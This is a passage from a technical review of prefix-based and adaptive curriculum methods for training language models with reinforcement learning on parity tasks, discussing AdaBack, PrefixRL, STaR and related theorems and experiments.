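Amani and colleagues also cite two theoretical papers on the order of training data: *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (Cornacchia and Mossel, 2023) and *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi, 2023). According to their summary, both papers prove that a network can learn much faster from a sequence of data distributions than from the same distributions mixed together. The advantage depends on easy examples being rare in the mixture. If they are common, training on the mixture may be more efficient.

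This condition fits the comparison between short and long chains. With five cut points, one in five mixed examples is of the easiest kind, but with a cut after each of 1,000 steps, only one in 1,000 is. The theorems do not cover prefix training on the chain of parities. Their easy examples are strings with an uneven balance of zeros and ones, on which a partly correct set of positions earns partial credit. In the chain of parities, the X bits are uniform however much of the solution the program reveals, and an example is easy only because few steps remain.

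Mixing has another drawback, according to *UFT* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2025). A model that trains with prefixes until the end of training may do badly at test time, when it gets none. The paper's method, Unified Fine-Tuning, smoothly reduces the average share of the solution revealed from 95% to 5% over the first 300 of 500 training steps, and then reveals nothing. This schedule is the same for every problem, however quickly the model learns each one. The method also trains the model to imitate the revealed part.

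### How AdaBack decides what to reveal

The method of Amani and colleagues, AdaBack (short for adaptive backtracking), gives each training example its own schedule. For each one, the program stores an interval from ρ_min to ρ_max, initially from 0 to 1, for the share of the solution to reveal. On each pass through the data, it draws a share ρ uniformly from this interval and reveals that share of the solution's tokens, rounded down to a whole number. The model then writes eight completions. If r is their average reward and τ the threshold, the update is

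if r < τ: ρ_min ← ρ

if r ≥ τ: ρ_max ← ρ and ρ_min ← 0.

The program reveals more of the solution after a failure and less after a success. A success also makes every share below the current one available again.

The threshold is 0.5, which the average reward reaches when at least four of the eight completions are correct. Amani and colleagues chose this value because a reward that is either 0 or 1 varies most when success and failure are equally likely.

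The next table follows one example through four updates, with invented results. The solution has 32 tokens, and the interval starts at its widest.

| Pass | Interval | Share drawn | Tokens revealed | Z bits left | Correct | Average reward | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0.60 | 19 | 7 | 0 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.60–1 |
| 2 | 0.60–1 | 0.95 | 30 | 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.66 | 0–0.95 |
| 3 | 0–0.95 | 0.40 | 12 | 10 | 0 of 8 | 0.10 | 0.40–0.95 |
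| 4 | 0.40–0.95 | 0.88 | 28 | 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.55 | 0–0.88 |

On the first pass the model has to guess seven Z bits and fails, but on the second it has to guess only one. By the fourth pass it has learned the last step, partly from other examples, so it gets two steps right about half the time.

In 10% of attempts, the program reveals none of the solution, whatever the interval. Otherwise, a model that found most examples difficult would rarely practise writing a whole solution, as the test requires. Amani and colleagues found that training also converged more slowly without these attempts. When training first reaches an example, its interval starts from a running average of the other examples' intervals.

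Under this rule ρ_max can fall but never rise, so a lucky success permanently limits how much the program can reveal. A model that guesses gets at least four of eight completions right about 11% of the time with two steps hidden, and about 1% of the time with three. These lucky successes should do little harm, because two thirds of groups are still useful even with three steps hidden. It would be more harmful if the model later lost the ability to complete a step, since the program could not return to longer prefixes.

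### Whether the free bit makes the rule easier to find

More frequent rewards do not fully explain why AdaBack works. SFT failed to learn the rule from 1,024 demonstrations, even though each one included the correct value of every Z. Amani and colleagues therefore add an argument about the free Y bits.

In the first section's example, the prompt is 1 0 1 1 and the correct output is 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1. If the first six bits of the output are revealed, then Z₃ = 0 and X₄ = 1, so the checker accepts 0 1 or 1 0 as the last two bits and rejects 0 0 and 1 1. More generally, after any correct prefix that ends with a Z, if the checker accepts a pair (Y, Z), it also accepts the pair with both bits flipped. The earlier bits are the same for both pairs, so Y must be one of the bits that determine Z.

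The learner then has to find only two more bits. For Z₁₆, this leaves 1,035 possible pairs instead of 16,215 sets of three. By the rough counts for fresh examples, the learner needs about 46 instead of about 2,200. Amani and colleagues conclude that 1,024 prompts are enough for AdaBack but not for SFT.

The inference is valid for a learner that knows Z is a parity and compares the two accepted pairs. Amani and colleagues say that they do not analyse the training dynamics, and gradient training may not make this comparison. To see why, write each bit as +1 or −1, let y and z be the last two bits that the model writes, and let c be the product of X_L and Z_{L−1}. The output is correct when y · z · c = 1, so the chance of success is

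½ + ½ · E[y · z · c].

Suppose the model chooses y by a fair coin toss. If m is its average z in a given context, the gradient that trains z is proportional to the average of y · c · ∇m. This is the same correlation with a product of three bits that a network would have to detect when training on random demonstrations, so the average gradient has no degree-two signal. Comparing both values of Y after one prefix rules out accidental fits, because a set of three bits without Y predicts the same Z in both cases and is right in exactly one. But it does not strengthen the signal from the correct set.

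The free bit could help in a different way, which Amani and colleagues do not discuss. If the model comes to prefer one value of Y, then y has an average a that differs from zero. As long as z does not yet depend on y, the chance of success becomes

½ + ½ · a · E[m · c].

The gradient for z now includes a correlation with c, which is a product of only two bits. With 47 visible bits, the signal is roughly 1/√47, or 0.15, for degree two and 1/47, or 0.02, for degree three. If the model writes one value of Y 60% of the time, a is 0.2, which reduces the degree-two signal to about 0.03, still stronger than the degree-three signal. If the model always writes 0 for Y, Z is the parity of X_L and Z_{L−1}. The reward does not favour either value of Y, so it does not prevent the model from developing such a preference.

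This explanation is an interpretation and has not been proved. It seems to matter that the model can vary Y, or hold it constant, and have the checker grade the result. SFT allows neither, because a fixed demonstration gives one random Y at each step. Reinforcement learning also provides more than one example per prompt, since there are 2ᵏ correct completions when k steps are hidden. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows the same choices in principle, but on a 16-step chain the model almost never earns a reward for them.

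AdaBack therefore gets information that SFT on 1,024 fixed solutions lacks, even though both methods start from the same solutions. Two more SFT experiments could test how much this matters. One would keep the 1,024 prompts but draw new Y bits, and compute the matching Z bits, on every pass. The other would set every Y in the demonstrations to 0, which turns each Z after the first into a parity of degree two. If SFT succeeded in either experiment, at least part of AdaBack's advantage would come from the choice of Y rather than from the prefixes.

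AdaBack can cut a solution after any token, so about half its prefixes end with a Y. The model then cannot choose the Y and must supply the one correct value of Z for it.

### Guarantees for training with prefixes

Training on partly solved problems might produce a model that is good at finishing solutions but bad at starting them. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reuse your FLOPs* that the best models do not have this problem. Their method, PrefixRL, trains on the original problems and a fixed set of prefixed problems, and updates the model only on tokens that the model writes itself.

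They assume that every solution used for a prefix is correct and that some model in the class under study would write exactly these solutions with probability 1. Any model that maximises the total reward on both kinds of problem then also maximises the reward on the original problems. This is because the model that reproduces the solutions gets full reward on both kinds, so a model that gets less than full reward on the original problems cannot have the highest total.

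To meet the assumption on the chain of parities, a model would have to memorise the 16 random Y bits in each of 1,024 demonstrations. But the conclusion holds there without it, because a model that knows the three-bit rule can complete every correct prefix and solve every prompt from the start. The theorem describes the best possible model and does not establish whether training finds it.

Setlur and colleagues address training itself in a second theorem. After T updates with N rollouts each, the average reward on the training problems falls short of the maximum by at most about

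√(KL / T) + √(log(T · |F| / δ) / N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. KL measures how unlikely the given solutions are under the starting model. For a model that guesses all 32 bits, it is 32 · ln 2, or about 22, and it grows only in proportion to the length of the output. Without prefixes, the rarity of correct outputs would enter as a factor of 65,536.

F is a finite class of candidate functions that estimate the chance of success after each possible next token. The theorem assumes that F contains the correct function for every model that could arise in training, and that the algorithm can find the member of F that best fits the rollouts. For the chain of parities, the correct function depends on the hidden parities, so finding it is the same kind of problem that is hard to solve by gradient training. The theorem assumes the algorithm can solve it. The guarantee covers reward on the training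 problems but not on new prompts.

Setlur and colleagues then construct a worst case in which prefixes make an enormous difference. The only rewarded output is a hidden string of H bits, and PrefixRL has one demonstration that contains it. They state that the model trained with prefixes ends up ahead of the one trained without them by at least

1 − T · N · e^(−H).

The product T · N is the total number of rollouts, so the gap stays close to 1 unless T · N is exponential in H. For a binary string, the proof gives a bound with 2^(−H) in place of e^(−H). At H = 16, a learner could try all 65,536 strings, whereas e^(−16) would suggest that it needs about nine million attempts.

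Rewards are rare in this construction, as in the chain of parities, but there is no rule to learn, so SFT would solve it immediately by memorising the one demonstration. The result therefore shows an advantage for prefix training over reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It does not show the advantage that the parity experiment is supposed to establish, over SFT and over SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

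Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a search tree, in which each of H steps offers B choices and K of the final outcomes are correct. For any reinforcement learning algorithm without hints, there is a tree on which it needs at least Bᴴ/(4K) attempts to reach a 50% chance of success. With the dimensions of the chain of parities (B = 2, H = 32 and K = 65,536), this gives 16,384 attempts. With hints and a small enough weight on imitation, they prove that a number of attempts of order

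B · H⁵ · (log B)² / Δ²

is enough, where Δ is the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect output.

With Δ = 0.9 and constants left out, this comes to about 40 million attempts for L = 16, far more than the lower limit for training without hints. The two figures become equal only at about L = 32, where both are above a billion. The theorem shows that the number of attempts needed with hints does not grow exponentially, but it doesn't imply an advantage at the size of the experiment. The tree also represents a single problem, so the analysis does not cover whether a rule learned on one prompt helps with another.

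### Choosing the problems instead

Training can also adapt by selecting which problems to work on. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. The algorithm trains a series of models and combines their answers by vote. For each new model, it uses the checker to find prompts that the earlier models tend to get wrong, and requests demonstrations mainly for those.

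Ordinary SFT needs about d/ε demonstrations to reach an error rate of ε, where d measures the complexity of the model class. With this selection, about d are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an error rate of 1%, this cuts the number from about 100d to about d. The saving is exponential in the sense that the number of demonstrations depends on ε only through log(1/ε). The algorithm still needs about d/ε prompts, but it can check most of them without a demonstration.

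The theorem assumes that models are deterministic, that one of them is perfect, and that each prompt has one correct final answer. Rajaraman and colleagues extend it to models that sample their outputs, with a weaker guarantee. The chain of parities does not fit this framework because each prompt has 65,536 correct outputs and the checker examines all the Z bits, not just a final answer. A more basic obstacle is that each model in the series must reach 75% accuracy on its selected prompts. If SFT gets almost every prompt wrong, as it did on the chain of parities, selecting the difficult prompts keeps almost all of them.

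They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning, where selection reduces the number of rollouts from about d · C/ε to d · C + d/ε, with C the coverage coefficient of the starting model. Poor coverage still adds rollouts, but the number it adds no longer grows with the required accuracy.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that breaking long problems into shorter ones can reduce this remaining requirement. The paper studies computations in which a fixed rule turns the current state and the next input into a new state, such as adding a list of numbers modulo k. Its algorithm learns to carry out short blocks of B steps and joins them. Because errors add up across blocks, the algorithm combines several models for each block to improve accuracy.

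The starting model then needs good coverage only on blocks of length B, not on the whole problem. With the Y bits supplied as inputs, the chain of parities becomes a computation of this kind. The state is Zᵢ₋₁, the input is the pair (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), and the rule is a table with eight entries, so d is at most 8. A guessing model has a coverage coefficient of 2 on single-step blocks, compared with 65,536 on the full chain. With single-step blocks, the part of the bound that depends on coverage is fewer than 300 calls to the checker, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

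This gain depends on a stronger checker and a much easier rule. The checker can verify any intermediate state, so the algorithm can learn a block without waiting for the end of the chain. In prefix training, the reward comes only after the last step, which is why AdaBack has to work backwards. The rule is easier because it is known from the start which three bits matter.

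## Experiment: the chain-of-parities test

Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on the chain of parities with one prompt length, L = 16 bits, and one model, Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta language model with about one billion parameters. The training set contained 1,024 prompts with one correct solution each. They liken the task to the blind cliff walk, an exploration problem in which an agent must choose correctly at every step of a path and receives a reward only at the end. In the chain of parities, the correct choices also depend on the prompt.

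The training set covers at most 1.6% of the 65,536 possible prompts of this length. The test therefore measures whether a trained model can handle new prompts, but only those of the length it trained on.

### The three runs

SFT on the 1,024 solutions first taught the model the output format. Standard GRPO and AdaBack both started from the resulting model. Both used eight rollouts per prompt, a batch size of 256 and a reward of 1 for a fully correct output or 0.1 for the right number of bits. In general, training runs in the paper lasted at least 10,000 iterations, and standard GRPO ran at least as long as AdaBack.

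AdaBack learned the task in under 700 iterations, while the share of the solution it revealed fell. Standard GRPO stayed at a reward of 0.1 on both training and test prompts. The third run used R3, the earlier method that mixes prefixes of all lengths, and cut solutions at every space between bits. Its test reward reached only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

These rewards are easier to compare as success rates. If every output has the right number of bits and a fraction *a* of outputs are fully correct, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.9*a*. A reward of 0.8 therefore means that about 78% of R3's outputs were fully correct. If all 16 steps were equally reliable, R3 got each Z right 98.4% of the time, so it had nearly learned the task. For standard GRPO, a success rate of one in 65,536 would raise the average reward by only 0.000014, too little to see on a graph.

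### How many correct outputs standard GRPO should have met

A model that guesses every Z has a one in 65,536 chance of writing a correct output. The appendix lists 10,000 iterations with a batch size of 256, which could mean 256 prompts with eight rollouts each or 256 rollouts in total. The first reading gives 20.5 million rollouts, of which about 312 should have been correct. The second gives 2.56 million, of which about 39 should have been correct.

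The table gives the same estimate for other lengths.

| L | Chance of a correct output | Expected in 10,000 iterations (2,048 rollouts each) | Expected in 10,000 iterations (256 rollouts each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 16 | 1 in 65,536 | 312 | 39 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 32 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.005 | 0.0006 |

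At L = 16, "too little signal" describes the failure better than "no signal". Even with an expected count of 39 correct outputs, the probability of getting none is below one in 10¹⁶. "No signal" would be nearly accurate from about L = 24.

The estimate assumes that SFT taught the model the format but nothing about the rule. If SFT also taught it Z₁, the counts double. If SFT instead left the model giving almost the same output each time it saw a given prompt, the successes would cluster in a few groups, and fewer groups would contain both correct and incorrect outputs.

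The 312 correct outputs provide little training data, since SFT had already failed with 1,024 demonstrations. By a rough count, the model needs about 361 fresh examples to learn Z₂ and 2,209 to learn Z₁₆. Correct outputs were also rare, appearing once every 32 iterations by the larger estimate and once every 256 by the smaller.

AdaBack produced far more rewarded completions than standard GRPO. It targets an average reward near 0.5, which corresponds to 44% of completions being correct. Over 700 iterations of 2,048 rollouts, that would give more than 600,000 rewarded completions, compared with about 22 expected from standard GRPO. Most of AdaBack's completions are shorter, so each contains fewer new bits, but the difference is still very large.

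Formatting errors may have obscured some of the signal that standard GRPO did receive. Suppose none of the eight outputs in a group is correct, and one has the wrong number of bits. That output gets a reward of 0 and the others get 0.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the malformed output gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. Although the rewards differ by only 0.1, these advantages are the same size as those in a group with one correct output, with the signs reversed. If the fine-tuned model made such an error once in 1,000 outputs, there would be about 65 of these groups for every group with a correct output. They would teach the model to keep to the format, which it mostly did already. Amani and colleagues kept the format reward for consistency, though they note that models that start from SFT did not need it.

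### Prefixes or adaptivity

R3 is the most informative comparison because it also reveals prefixes of the solution but does not adapt their length to each example. Standard GRPO and R3 both ran for thousands of iterations, but only R3 learned most of the task. Revealing part of the solution therefore seems to determine whether training succeeds, while adapting the length to each example mainly affects speed.

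Amani and colleagues report a twentyfold difference in speed between AdaBack and R3. They compare the point at which AdaBack learned the task with a point at which R3 still got about one output in five wrong, so the real difference could be larger. But adaptivity may not account for all of the difference. With 32 output bits, R3 has about 32 possible starting points, and only about 3% of its attempts begin without a prefix. AdaBack begins without one at least 10% of the time by design, and more often as the model improves. Since the test never supplies a prefix, some of AdaBack's advantage could come from this extra practice. Running R3 with the same 10% rule would separate the two effects.

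The difference is much smaller on mathematics problems. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) wrote their own versions of AdaBack and an R3-style mixture and trained both for 1,200 steps on 128 competition problems that the language model Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all 64 attempts. AdaBack averaged 45.8% across nine benchmarks, and the mixture averaged 45.2%. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the scores were 32.8% and 30.6%.

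Unlike the original, their AdaBack reveals whole reasoning steps and puts them in the prompt as a hint instead of having the model continue from them. The mixture used only five levels of guidance, so one attempt in five came without a hint. That makes mixing much less wasteful than it is with 32 starting points, which fits the explanation that adaptivity matters more on long chains.

Zhu and Han also tried another adaptation rule that lowers the maximum guidance after a success and changes nothing after a failure, whereas AdaBack raises the minimum after a failure. This rule scored 47.3% and 34.0%, so the choice of rule mattered about as much as the choice between AdaBack and a mixture.

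*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) attributes more benefit to adaptivity. Its method, AdaPrefix-GRPO, adjusts the length of each prefix to keep the success rate near a target and gradually removes the prefix. With the same compute, it did better on mathematics than a method with fixed prefixes. However, a fixed prefix is a weaker baseline than R3, because R3 includes attempts from every starting point.

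Even AdaBack may not need to work backwards through all 16 steps. Setlur and colleagues found that training only on problems with prefixes also improved performance on the same problems without them. They call this back-generalization and say their theory does not explain it. Back-generalization seems especially likely in the chain of parities, because the same rule applies at every step after the first. A model that has learned the last few steps might already know most of what it needs for the earlier ones. Training a model with at least half of each solution revealed, then testing it with none revealed, would show how well it applies the rule to the earlier steps.

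### A solution that needs no parity

AdaBack's success also does not prove that the model learned to compute a parity of three bits. As the first section noted, a model can always be correct by copying each Xᵢ into Yᵢ and writing 0 for every Z. A similar strategy works after a revealed prefix. If the prefix ends with a Z, the model can copy Xᵢ into Yᵢ and Zᵢ₋₁ into Zᵢ. The rule then gives

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁,

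so every further step is correct.

If the prefix ends with a Y, the model has to supply one Z for a Y it did not generate. A model that only copies would get this Z right half the time and every later Z right. All eight completions in a group continue from the same Y, so they would be all correct or all wrong, and half of such groups would reach AdaBack's threshold. A model could therefore get through most of the curriculum by copying alone and earn full reward on the test, where there is no prefix.

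Reinforcement learning could also find this solution more easily than the parity rule. If the model's Yᵢ matches Xᵢ 60% of the time, copying Zᵢ₋₁ into Zᵢ is right 60% of the time. The reward signal for copying one bit is much easier to detect than the signal for computing a parity of two or three. The more often the model copies Z, the more reward it gets for copying X, and vice versa.

This is only a possibility, because the published curves show rewards and revealed shares, which do not distinguish a model that copies from one that has learned the rule. A direct test would be to supply random Y bits and measure how often the trained model gives the right Z.

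If AdaBack's model copies X, it solved a different problem from the one SFT was given. The Y bits in the demonstrations are random, so SFT cannot learn to copy and has to find the three-bit rule. If every Yᵢ in the demonstrations equalled Xᵢ, the task would be easy for SFT too, since the model would only have to learn to copy X and insert zeros, probably from far fewer than 1,024 examples. The reported failure of SFT therefore depends partly on how the demonstrations fill in the free bits.

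### Which failures the runs show

Amani and colleagues state that SFT, reinforcement learning and their combination all fail on this task, but they show a separate curve only for the combination. The result of SFT alone appears indirectly, as the reward near 0.1 that the fine-tuned model gets at the start of GRPO. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on individual Z bits would be more informative than this reward.

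This experiment used SFT to teach the format. Stopping training based on validation performance is reasonable when preparing a model for reinforcement learning, but it is a poor test of how much the model could learn from the same data through SFT.

Amani and colleagues report no parity result for reinforcement learning without SFT, although they report runs from both starting points for the mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning from the base model would very likely fail on the parity task. The model would first have to learn the format, which the 0.1 reward could teach it, and would then be guessing the Z bits just as the fine-tuned model does. But this is an inference from the success rate. They also report no parity result for AdaBack from the base model, so the experiment does not show whether AdaBack needs the supervised start.

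The abstract describes AdaBack as solving the task "reliably", but the paper does not report how many times each method was run with different random seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between AdaBack and standard GRPO, because their success rates are so far apart. It could affect the comparison with R3, where one slow run might not reflect the usual speed.

### Comparisons that would locate the cause

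SFT followed by GRPO may have failed because of too few demonstrations, too little training, rewards that were too rare, or something particular to this model. The table lists experiments that would distinguish between these causes.

| Comparison | What it would show | Reported for parity? |
|---|---|---|
| More demonstrations | Whether SFT lacks data | No, only 1,024 |
| Longer SFT | Whether SFT stopped too early | No |
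| Longer standard GRPO | Whether rare successes add up | In part: it ran at least as long as AdaBack |
| A reward for each Z | Whether the all-or-nothing reward is the obstacle | No |
| Other values of L | Where standard GRPO stops working | No, only 16 |
| Prefixes without adaptation | Whether adaptivity is necessary | Yes, with R3 |
| Other models | Whether the result depends on Llama 3.2 1B | No |

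Giving GRPO a reward for each Z would be the most direct test of the explanation for its failure. If GRPO then learned the task from the same prompts and starting model, neither the model nor the number of prompts could be the obstacle. GRPO with this reward would also be a stronger baseline for AdaBack. Both methods would use information that standard GRPO lacks, with GRPO getting it from the checker and AdaBack from the demonstrations.

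Shorter chains would test whether rare rewards explain GRPO's failure. At L = 8, a batch of 2,048 rollouts should contain about eight correct outputs from the start, so standard GRPO ought to make progress. At L = 12, a correct output should appear about once every two iterations. If GRPO failed even at L = 8, rare rewards could not be the whole explanation.

The argument about SFT concerns how the number of demonstrations needed grows with L, so testing it requires varying both, not using one length and one training set. For example, success with 10,000 demonstrations at L = 16 would confirm that the reported failure comes from a shortage of data.

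It is harder to judge whether standard GRPO would succeed with longer training. On the larger estimate, it would need about 33,000 iterations to sample 1,024 correct outputs, and about 71,000 to sample the 2,209 in the rough count for Z₁₆. On the smaller estimate, both figures are eight times as high. They may be too high, because the rate of correct outputs would rise once the model began to learn. They may also be too low, because GRPO uses each success for one small update, whereas SFT can train on the same demonstration many times. A plateau over 10,000 iterations is therefore good evidence that standard GRPO is much slower than AdaBack, but weak evidence that it would never learn.

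Most of these runs should need little compute, since a parity output has only 32 bits, while the mathematics experiments allowed outputs of up to 2,048 tokens. The whole project used about 80,000 processor-hours on Nvidia A100s.

Later studies have mostly used the method but not the task. Zhu and Han test prefixes on mathematics, as does *Max Out GRPO Signal*, and Setlur and colleagues prove a worst-case separation using a hidden string with no parity rule. Amani and colleagues' additions to their own paper also concerned mathematics. The abstract on ICLR's poster page lists two mathematics benchmarks and the one in the conference proceedings lists three, but both make the same claim about parity. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeds on a different parity task.

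## Experiment: parity data with few worked solutions

Supervised training alone fails on another parity task, but supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning succeeds. Nikolaos Tsilivis, Eran Malach, Karen Ullrich and Julia Kempe presented this result in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* at ICLR 2026.

### Two kinds of training example

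Each prompt is a string of d random bits, and the answer is the parity of all of them. A fraction p of the training examples give a worked solution, which lists all d running parities and so ends with the answer. The rest give only the answer. For the prompt 1 0 1 1 0, the worked solution is 1 1 0 1 1 and the answer alone is 1. Both forms finish with an end marker.

The short form is much harder than the worked solution. Each step of a worked solution combines at most two earlier bits, while the short form requires computing a parity of degree d in a single step. A degree of d = 50 is well beyond the roughly 30 bits at which ordinary networks failed in earlier experiments.

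### What each stage of training achieved

The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to predict the next token, which is also the objective of SFT. Each of the 50,000 training steps used 256 new examples, for a total of 12.8 million. With d = 50 and p = 0.75, the model soon answered test prompts correctly by writing out the running parities. With p = 0.25, its accuracy was still about 50% at the end of training, and it typically wrote a single bit. These results are for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of drawing one at random.

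The researchers then trained the p = 0.25 model with GRPO, using four rollouts per prompt and a reward that depended only on the last bit. Accuracy rose to 100% almost immediately, and the typical output grew from one bit to 50. This stage used a tiny fraction of the examples the first stage used.

Two other algorithms, REINFORCE and STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), gave similar results. REINFORCE weights each rollout by the difference between its reward and the average reward. STaR keeps only the rollouts that pass the check and fine-tunes the model on them as if they were demonstrations. In further tests with GRPO, the researchers varied the transformer's design and used two, four or eight layers. Supervised training alone did not reliably solve the task in any of these versions.

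Supervised training alone can succeed on short strings. With 11 or 12 bits, some runs eventually learned to give the correct answer in one step. Between 6 and 12 bits, the number of examples that reinforcement learning saved seemed to grow exponentially, although only one of three supervised runs at 12 bits succeeded within 100,000 steps. These results are a weak guide to what happens at 50 bits, because the model could memorise the answers for short strings. A run of 25.6 million examples includes each of the 4,096 possible 12-bit strings about 6,250 times, but there are about 10¹⁵ possible 50-bit strings, which is too many to memorise.

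### Why the model stops after one bit

Sampling from the model shows that it has learned much more than its greedy accuracy suggests. With probability p, the same as the share in its training data, it writes a worked solution, which is almost always correct. Otherwise it guesses a single bit. Its sampled accuracy is therefore

p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2,

which is 62.5% for p = 0.25. The transformers' measured accuracy matched this formula.

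Greedy decoding hides this ability. A worked solution always starts with a copy of the first input bit, x₁. A short answer equals x₁ half the time, and the model cannot predict when. The first output bit therefore equals x₁ in more than half of all examples, so greedy decoding always begins with x₁. The model must then either continue or stop. A share p of all examples begin with x₁ and continue, while a share (1 − p)/2 begin with x₁ and stop. Greedy decoding continues only if the first share is larger:

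2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

For p = 0.25, the shares are 0.25 and 0.375, so the model writes x₁ and stops, which gives the right answer half the time. In runs with d = 25 and many values of p, the transformers switched from failure to success at about the predicted threshold.

Supervised training therefore fails partly because of greedy decoding, and the model should be able to answer correctly without reinforcement learning. If the program forbade the end marker after the first bit, the p = 0.25 model would write out the running parities. A majority vote over sampled outputs would also work. If each output is right 62.5% of the time, the majority of 101 outputs is right about 99.5% of the time. Removing the short examples from the training data would also solve the problem, since p would then be 1.

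### How rewards make worked solutions common

A worked solution from this model almost always passes the check, whereas a one-bit guess passes half the time. If training keeps only the outputs that pass, the share of worked solutions rises to

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p).

The odds of a worked solution, p/(1 − p), double in each round. Starting from p = 0.25, one round raises them from 1:3 to 2:3, which brings the share of worked solutions to 40%. This is above 1/3, so greedy decoding then produces full solutions. The table gives the same calculation for smaller values of p.

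| Starting share p | Sampled accuracy at the start | Rounds needed to pass 1/3 | Share after those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.5% | 1 | 40% |
| 10% | 55% | 3 | 47% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 4 | 46% |
| 1% | 50.5% | 6 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 9 | 34% |

This calculation describes STaR and assumes that the model fits the selected outputs exactly in each round. GRPO and REINFORCE favour worked solutions for the same reason, but they change the model in smaller steps.

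The outputs grow longer even though the reward doesn't depend on length, because long outputs are correct more often. Reinforcement learning mainly has to change one decision, whether to stop after the first bit. Continuing has a task-advantage ratio of 2, as Barzilai and colleagues measure it, because it doubles the chance of passing. In their parity example with 50 bits, the ratio for a single correct choice is only 1 + 2⁻⁴⁹.

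### When reinforcement learning fails

Reinforcement learning can fail if it starts too early. From some early checkpoints, GRPO made the outputs longer but did not make the model generalise. This is probably because a reward for the last bit favours long outputs once they are right slightly more often than guesses, but gives almost no information about which of the 50 steps is wrong. The model has to learn the steps from the demonstrations.

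The runs with rarer worked solutions fit this explanation. With p = 0.1, all three algorithms succeeded for most sampling temperatures after 20,000 supervised steps, when the model had seen about 512,000 worked solutions. With p = 0.05, they were unreliable after 20,000 steps (about 256,000 worked solutions) and succeeded more often after 50,000 (about 640,000). The number of worked solutions may therefore matter more than their share of the training data.

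The one notable exception in the main p = 0.25 experiment was STaR with a high sampling temperature and a reward for the last bit only. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more common, which adds errors to long outputs. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* attributes STaR's instability in this setting to the sparse reward and the lack of any penalty for wrong outputs.

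Suppose each of the 50 steps in a long output has a 2% chance of being wrong. Two errors cancel in the final bit, so the output passes whenever the number of errors is even, which happens 56.5% of the time. About 36% of the long outputs that pass then contain errors, and STaR trains on them as if they were correct. The odds of a long output also grow by a factor of only 1.13 per round, instead of 2 without errors, because guesses still pass half the time.

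Reinforcement learning could still succeed when the supervised data contained errors. When the researchers flipped the final bit in 10% or 20% of examples, it worked about as well as it did without these errors. In a harsher test, every running parity had a 10% chance of being wrong, and each error carried over into the later steps. The supervised model's sampled accuracy fell to chance, but with some combinations of algorithm and temperature, reinforcement learning still produced a model that generalised. The researchers don't explain why. The correct value may remain the most probable one at each step, so that sampling at a lower temperature produces solutions with fewer errors than those in the data.

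### What the theorems prove

The researchers also prove that the two stages work for a much simpler model, which uses a separate linear classifier for each output position and another to decide whether to stop after the first bit. The first bit's classifier receives only the d input bits. Later classifiers also receive the parity of the latest output bit with each input bit. One of these parities is the next running parity, so the classifier only has to learn which one.

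Theorem 1 covers supervised training with p between 0 and 3/4. After a number of steps polynomial in d, 1/p and 1/ε, the model writes the correct worked solution with probability p and the correct short answer with probability (1 − p)/2, up to an error of order ε. Under greedy decoding, it writes x₁ and stops if p is below 1/3, and writes the full solution if p is above 1/3.

Theorem 2 starts from such a model with p below 1/3 and applies STaR with a reward that checks the whole output. It accepts either a correct short answer or a solution in which every running parity is right. The odds of a worked solution roughly double in each round, so after a number of rounds of order

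log((1 − p)/p),

greedy decoding gives the full correct solution for every prompt. Both theorems hold with high probability. The total number of training steps is polynomial in d as long as p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. If p were exponentially small, the supervised stage would need exponentially many examples just to include enough worked solutions.

The simplified model matters most for the negative half of Theorem 1. The first classifier has no feature for the parity of all d bits, so it cannot represent the short answer. A transformer can represent this parity but does not learn it in the experiments. The theorem therefore assumes the difficulty of the short form instead of proving that training cannot overcome it. A separate lemma makes the result somewhat more general. A logistic model with every parity except the full one as a feature predicts the same probabilities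 for the first bit, so the threshold is still 1/3.

The theorems also don't predict realistic training times. The bound for the later output positions grows like d⁹/ε⁶. For d = 50, d⁹ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is more than the number of 50-bit strings. The paper calls the counts for the STaR rounds very pessimistic, partly because the proof restarts the model from zero in each round. Theorem 2 also doesn't cover GRPO or a reward for the last bit only, although both worked in the experiments.

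### Solutions that skip steps

In one variation of the experiment, the researchers added a third kind of example, an abridged solution that leaves out every second running parity. Each step after the first then combines three bits (the previous running parity and two new input bits), so it has degree three, like most steps in the chain of parities. With d = 15, the examples were 10% full worked solutions, 10% abridged solutions and 80% answers only.

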